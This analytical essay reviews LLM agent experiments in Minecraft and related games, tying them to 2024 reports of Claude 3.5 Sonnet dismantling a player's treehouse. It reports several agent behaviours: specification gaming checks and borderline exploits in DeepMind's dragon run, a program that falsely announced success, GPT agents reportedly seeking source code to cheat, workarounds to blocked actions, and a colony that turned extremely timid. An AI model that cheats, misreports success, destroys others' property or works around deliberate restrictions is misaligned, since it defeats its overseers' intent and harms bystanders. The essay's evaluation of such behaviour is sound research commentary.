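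Another participant listed things to measure, such as whether the bot stays inside a boundary, keeps villagers safe and leaves other players' chests alone. Cale thought the boundary was a poor test because a programmer could have the software block any move that crosses it, and testers would then learn very little about the model from a perfect score. Cale preferred a vaguer item on the list, whether the bot understands what other players want, as long as that included helping them have fun and not hurting things they care about.

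The other participant objected that almost no design could test whether the model had grasped the spirit of a request, because a Minecraft test shows only the bot's behavior. Researchers would also need to look at the model's internal workings, its written reasoning, or what it does when it seems to be in private. Cale replied that researchers could simply watch whether the AI does things like "chop down the tree house".

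Observers can count the damage a bot does by watching it, and even a count would improve on the stories from 2024. But watching wouldn't show whether the bot had recognized the house. Cale's complaint about boundaries also applies to treehouses, because developers who know about the test can protect every block a player has placed. The testers would have to keep changing what the players care about so that nobody could write the rule in advance.

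The two also discussed a possible way to make an AI considerate by having it try at every step to keep as many choices as possible open to the other players. This would have given Sonnet a reason not to wall janus in. Cale proposed trying the method in Minecraft and could imagine it going very well or very poorly.

The three tests below measured other things, mostly whether agents can cooperate and finish long tasks. Only MineCollab ran in Mindcraft. Google DeepMind's dragon hunt used plain Mineflayer. For the third, the start-up investor Y Combinator and its partner Olam Labs wrote their own software on top of Mineflayer.

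### Teamwork in Mindcraft

MineCollab, published in April 2025, has the set-up closest to the 2024 incidents because it includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing through Mindcraft. White and colleagues designed it to test teamwork, so every task needs at least two bots.

In the 90 cooking tests, the bots start on a farm that has all the ingredients and equipment, and must make dishes such as bread and a cake. In the 100 crafting tests, each bot holds some of the materials for an object such as a bookshelf, and may not have the recipe. In the 30 construction tests, the bots follow a blueprint, but no bot has everything required. One might be able to work only with stone and the other only with wood. Cooking and crafting are pass or fail, while the construction score measures how closely the result matches the blueprint.

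| Model | Crafting | Cooking | Construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B with extra training | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Sonnet came first in every column, which fits janus's impression of an unusually capable bot. But it failed more than half of the crafting tasks and over a third of the cooking tasks. These failures suggest that Sonnet's competence was patchy, though they don't contradict janus, since digging up gold alone is easier than cooking with others.

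Extra training on examples from Llama 3.3 70B's better runs raised a small model's crafting score from zero to 0.28, higher than Llama 3.3 70B's own score. How capable a bot looks therefore seems to depend a good deal on practice with Mindcraft's commands and tasks.

Success in cooking and crafting fell from as much as 90% with two bots to under 30% with five, even though larger teams can in theory divide the work. A larger team has to avoid making the same rabbit stew twice, using up the only milk, or crowding around one furnace. Success also fell by over 15% (the paper's abstract gives "as much as 15%") when White and colleagues hid a recipe or plan from some of the bots, so that a teammate had to explain it.

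White and colleagues often saw bots place a layer of stone blocks, only for other bots to destroy it completely. Bots undid earlier work especially often in longer tasks, where they had more to remember. This is the observation most relevant to the treehouse, but White and colleagues gave no figure for it.

These bots shared a goal, and demolishing the stone set all of them back. A bot can tear down a wall even when doing so works against its own goal. Someone who saw only the rubble might blame ruthlessness when the cause was poor coordination. This is decent evidence that the 2024 damage came from crude tools and missing information, especially since the software was the same.

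That doesn't fully explain why Sonnet took the treehouse apart, though. Sonnet was collecting logs to build with, so dismantling the house did help with its task. Forgetting about a teammate's wall is a different mistake from using a stranger's wall as lumber, though keeping better track of who built what might prevent both.

MineCollab did not score side effects. A team that cooked its rabbit stew but wrecked the farm would still pass. Damaging the building and failing to place blocks both lower the construction score, so we can't use the scores to tell which model was the most destructive.

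### Four agents against the Ender Dragon

By October 2026, agents could get through the whole game. Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave four agents, all running Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the monster that players traditionally treat as Minecraft's final challenge. To reach it, players have to make tools, collect rare items in a second dimension called the Nether, and find an underground stronghold with a portal to a third dimension, the End. The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having run 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

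Without Mindcraft's ready-made commands, the agents wrote their own JavaScript for Mineflayer and its pathfinding plugin. They divided the work among themselves through the game's chat and a shared memory. Faldor and colleagues also mention a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon with 37 high-level tools, an approach more like Mindcraft's.

A team that works toward one goal for more than a day is a much better test of goal pursuit than a bot fetching gold. The instructions allowed the agents to kill the dragon by "any means" within the rules of survival mode, but also told them to be honest and to pursue the objective rather than exploit flaws in the environment or its evaluation. A fifth agent, the Observer, compared the players' claims with the records and looked for specification gaming (meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose). It reported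 none, and the researchers found none in the sample of logs they reviewed themselves.

Some of the tactics were borderline, and a stricter judge might have called one of them an exploit. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents killed themselves by jumping into the void, because the game unloads an empty dimension, which would reset the dragon. They also read internal data about the dragon that a human player can't see, including the number of its current behavior phase. Faldor and colleagues point out that human players also use the jump as a shortcut, and they list the hidden information among the limitations of the run.

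The result is some evidence against the idea that a capable agent with a single goal will soon start cheating to reach it. But these agents had instructions not to cheat, so the run mostly shows that they could follow such instructions for a day. The Observer was also not a very independent check, because it ran on the same model as the players and could easily have judged fairness the same way.

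Before defeating the dragon, the team ran about 100 programs an hour. In roughly a day of further activity, it ran only 56 more. Unlike Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, these agents apparently didn't need to keep hunting dragons to be sure they had succeeded. However, the server records the dragon's defeat, which gave their goal an unusually clear finish that a goal like "We need gold" lacks.

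The run also makes the software explanation of janus's protective barrier more plausible. Leftover code from programs that had timed out caused enough trouble that the agents wrote a counter to make such code stop itself, and more than half of their programs refer to it. One program announced in the chat a success that hadn't happened. The agent that wrote it corrected the claim two minutes later, blaming "an unguarded script branch". So code can act in the game without a new decision by the model, even when the model is far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

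This was a single run on Easy difficulty, and no bystander's property was at stake. The agents set up their first base in a village, but only computer-controlled villagers live there, and Faldor and colleagues did not measure what happened to the village. The researchers could have paused or stopped the run at any time but had no reason to. Nobody tried to interrupt the agents, so we don't know how they would have responded to an owner's complaint.

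A version of the experiment with bystanders looks affordable, since the four players' use of the model up to the win cost about $520 at the introductory list price. Someone could build a few houses near the starting point, fill them with useful materials and repeat the experiment. Faldor and colleagues saved every program, its output and all of the chat. Similar records would partly answer the objection to Cale's proposal, although reviewers still couldn't see inside the model.

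### Fifty agents and the nearest trees

Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a much less successful team of agents. Y Combinator ran the study with Olam Labs, which builds multi-agent environments for AI developers. Morooka's *50体のAIに『マインクラフト』で文明づくりさせたらどうなるか。“ビビリお役所仕事集団”が誕生した* (2026) gives its publication date as 30 October 2026. The researchers put 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol into a survival world for three hours with one goal, "Build a thriving civilization." Their software was inspired by Mindcraft but separate from it. It let the agents write scripts, send one another private messages and keep files on a shared computer.

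In their first 90 seconds, the agents cut down almost every tree within reach of the starting point. This behavior, more than any other in the three tests, resembles the holes that janus kept falling into. Nobody had asked for the area to be cleared. But each agent may have taken a reasonable amount of wood. Most games of Minecraft begin with collecting it, and 50 human players who started in the same spot would probably clear the trees too.

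The agents did respond to the shortage. One called Ada, who had become the leader largely because her name came first in the directory, wrote a plan for the settlement. In it, she told the others to preserve and replant saplings, look for wood farther away, keep breeding pairs of livestock, and leave unripe wheat alone.

No one reported this much foresight from Sonnet in 2024, but the agents were protecting their own supplies. Their world had no neighbors, so the study didn't test whether they would respect other people's property, such as by not taking apart a neighbor's house for the logs.

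The colony then became extremely cautious. Of its 34 deaths, 22 came during the first night. Agents that died came back to life and lost only the gear they were carrying, but the colony spent the following nights huddled in shelters and gave up many of its more ambitious projects. After the third night, Ada told the agents to stop optional building and distant scouting and to "idle in lit closed shelters" until someone gave them a short task.

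When food ran short in the colony, an agent called Ines rationed it. In one message, she approved one cooked cod for a hungry agent, who was to take it from a particular chest, eat it and report how it affected his hunger. According to 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, four agents spent 11 minutes deciding who should be the only one allowed to fertilize a wheat field. The colony sent about 5,900 messages in all.

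The phrase janus used for Sonnet, "locked in", hardly fits this group. An agent determined to build a civilization no matter what should have noticed that dying had little consequence. The Gemini agents did notice, and sometimes died on purpose. The two teams differed in their model, their software and how clear their goal was, so we can't tell which difference made one reckless and the other timid. The contrast is a good reason not to treat either Sonnet's behavior on one server or the colony's timidity as typical of AI agents in Minecraft.

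### Cheating and workarounds in other games

Y Combinator and Olam Labs also had GPT-6.1 Sol agents compete against agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ten agents from each side played Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which each team protects its bed and tries to destroy its opponents' beds. Each side had 50 agents in Mindustry, a separate game that combines factory building with combat. The GPT side won six of the seven Mindustry matches, 快科技 reports.

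According to ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), GPT agents were more prone to "cheating" by seeking out source code that might give them an advantage, while Claude agents did not exploit the game's mechanics. The text is an AI-generated summary of a ZDNET article. It doesn't specify how many attempts there were, whether the GPT agents found anything useful, or whether the rules forbade them to look. If the rules didn't, reading the source code may be closer to studying a strategy guide than to specification gaming.

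Even so, this comparison is more relevant to the first reading than the Minecraft colony is. Two models played the same games and apparently differed in how far they would go to win, so the model seems to affect how an agent pursues a goal. The comparison doesn't support the idea that Claude models in particular are ruthless. The Claude side played Bed Wars defensively and, according to ClawBeat, was the side that didn't cheat. However, Claude Opus 5.5 is a much later model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may have little in common with it.

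In Bed Wars, a faulty tool also left agents unable to break blocks. 快科技 reports that the GPT agents diagnosed the problem and shared a workaround with their team, while some Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. Most users would prefer the GPT agents' response, since the tool was broken. But the same persistence would be a problem if a developer had disabled block-breaking on purpose, for example to protect a treehouse. Bed Wars couldn't show whether the GPT agents would tell a deliberate restriction from a fault, because breaking the other team's blocks is part of the game.
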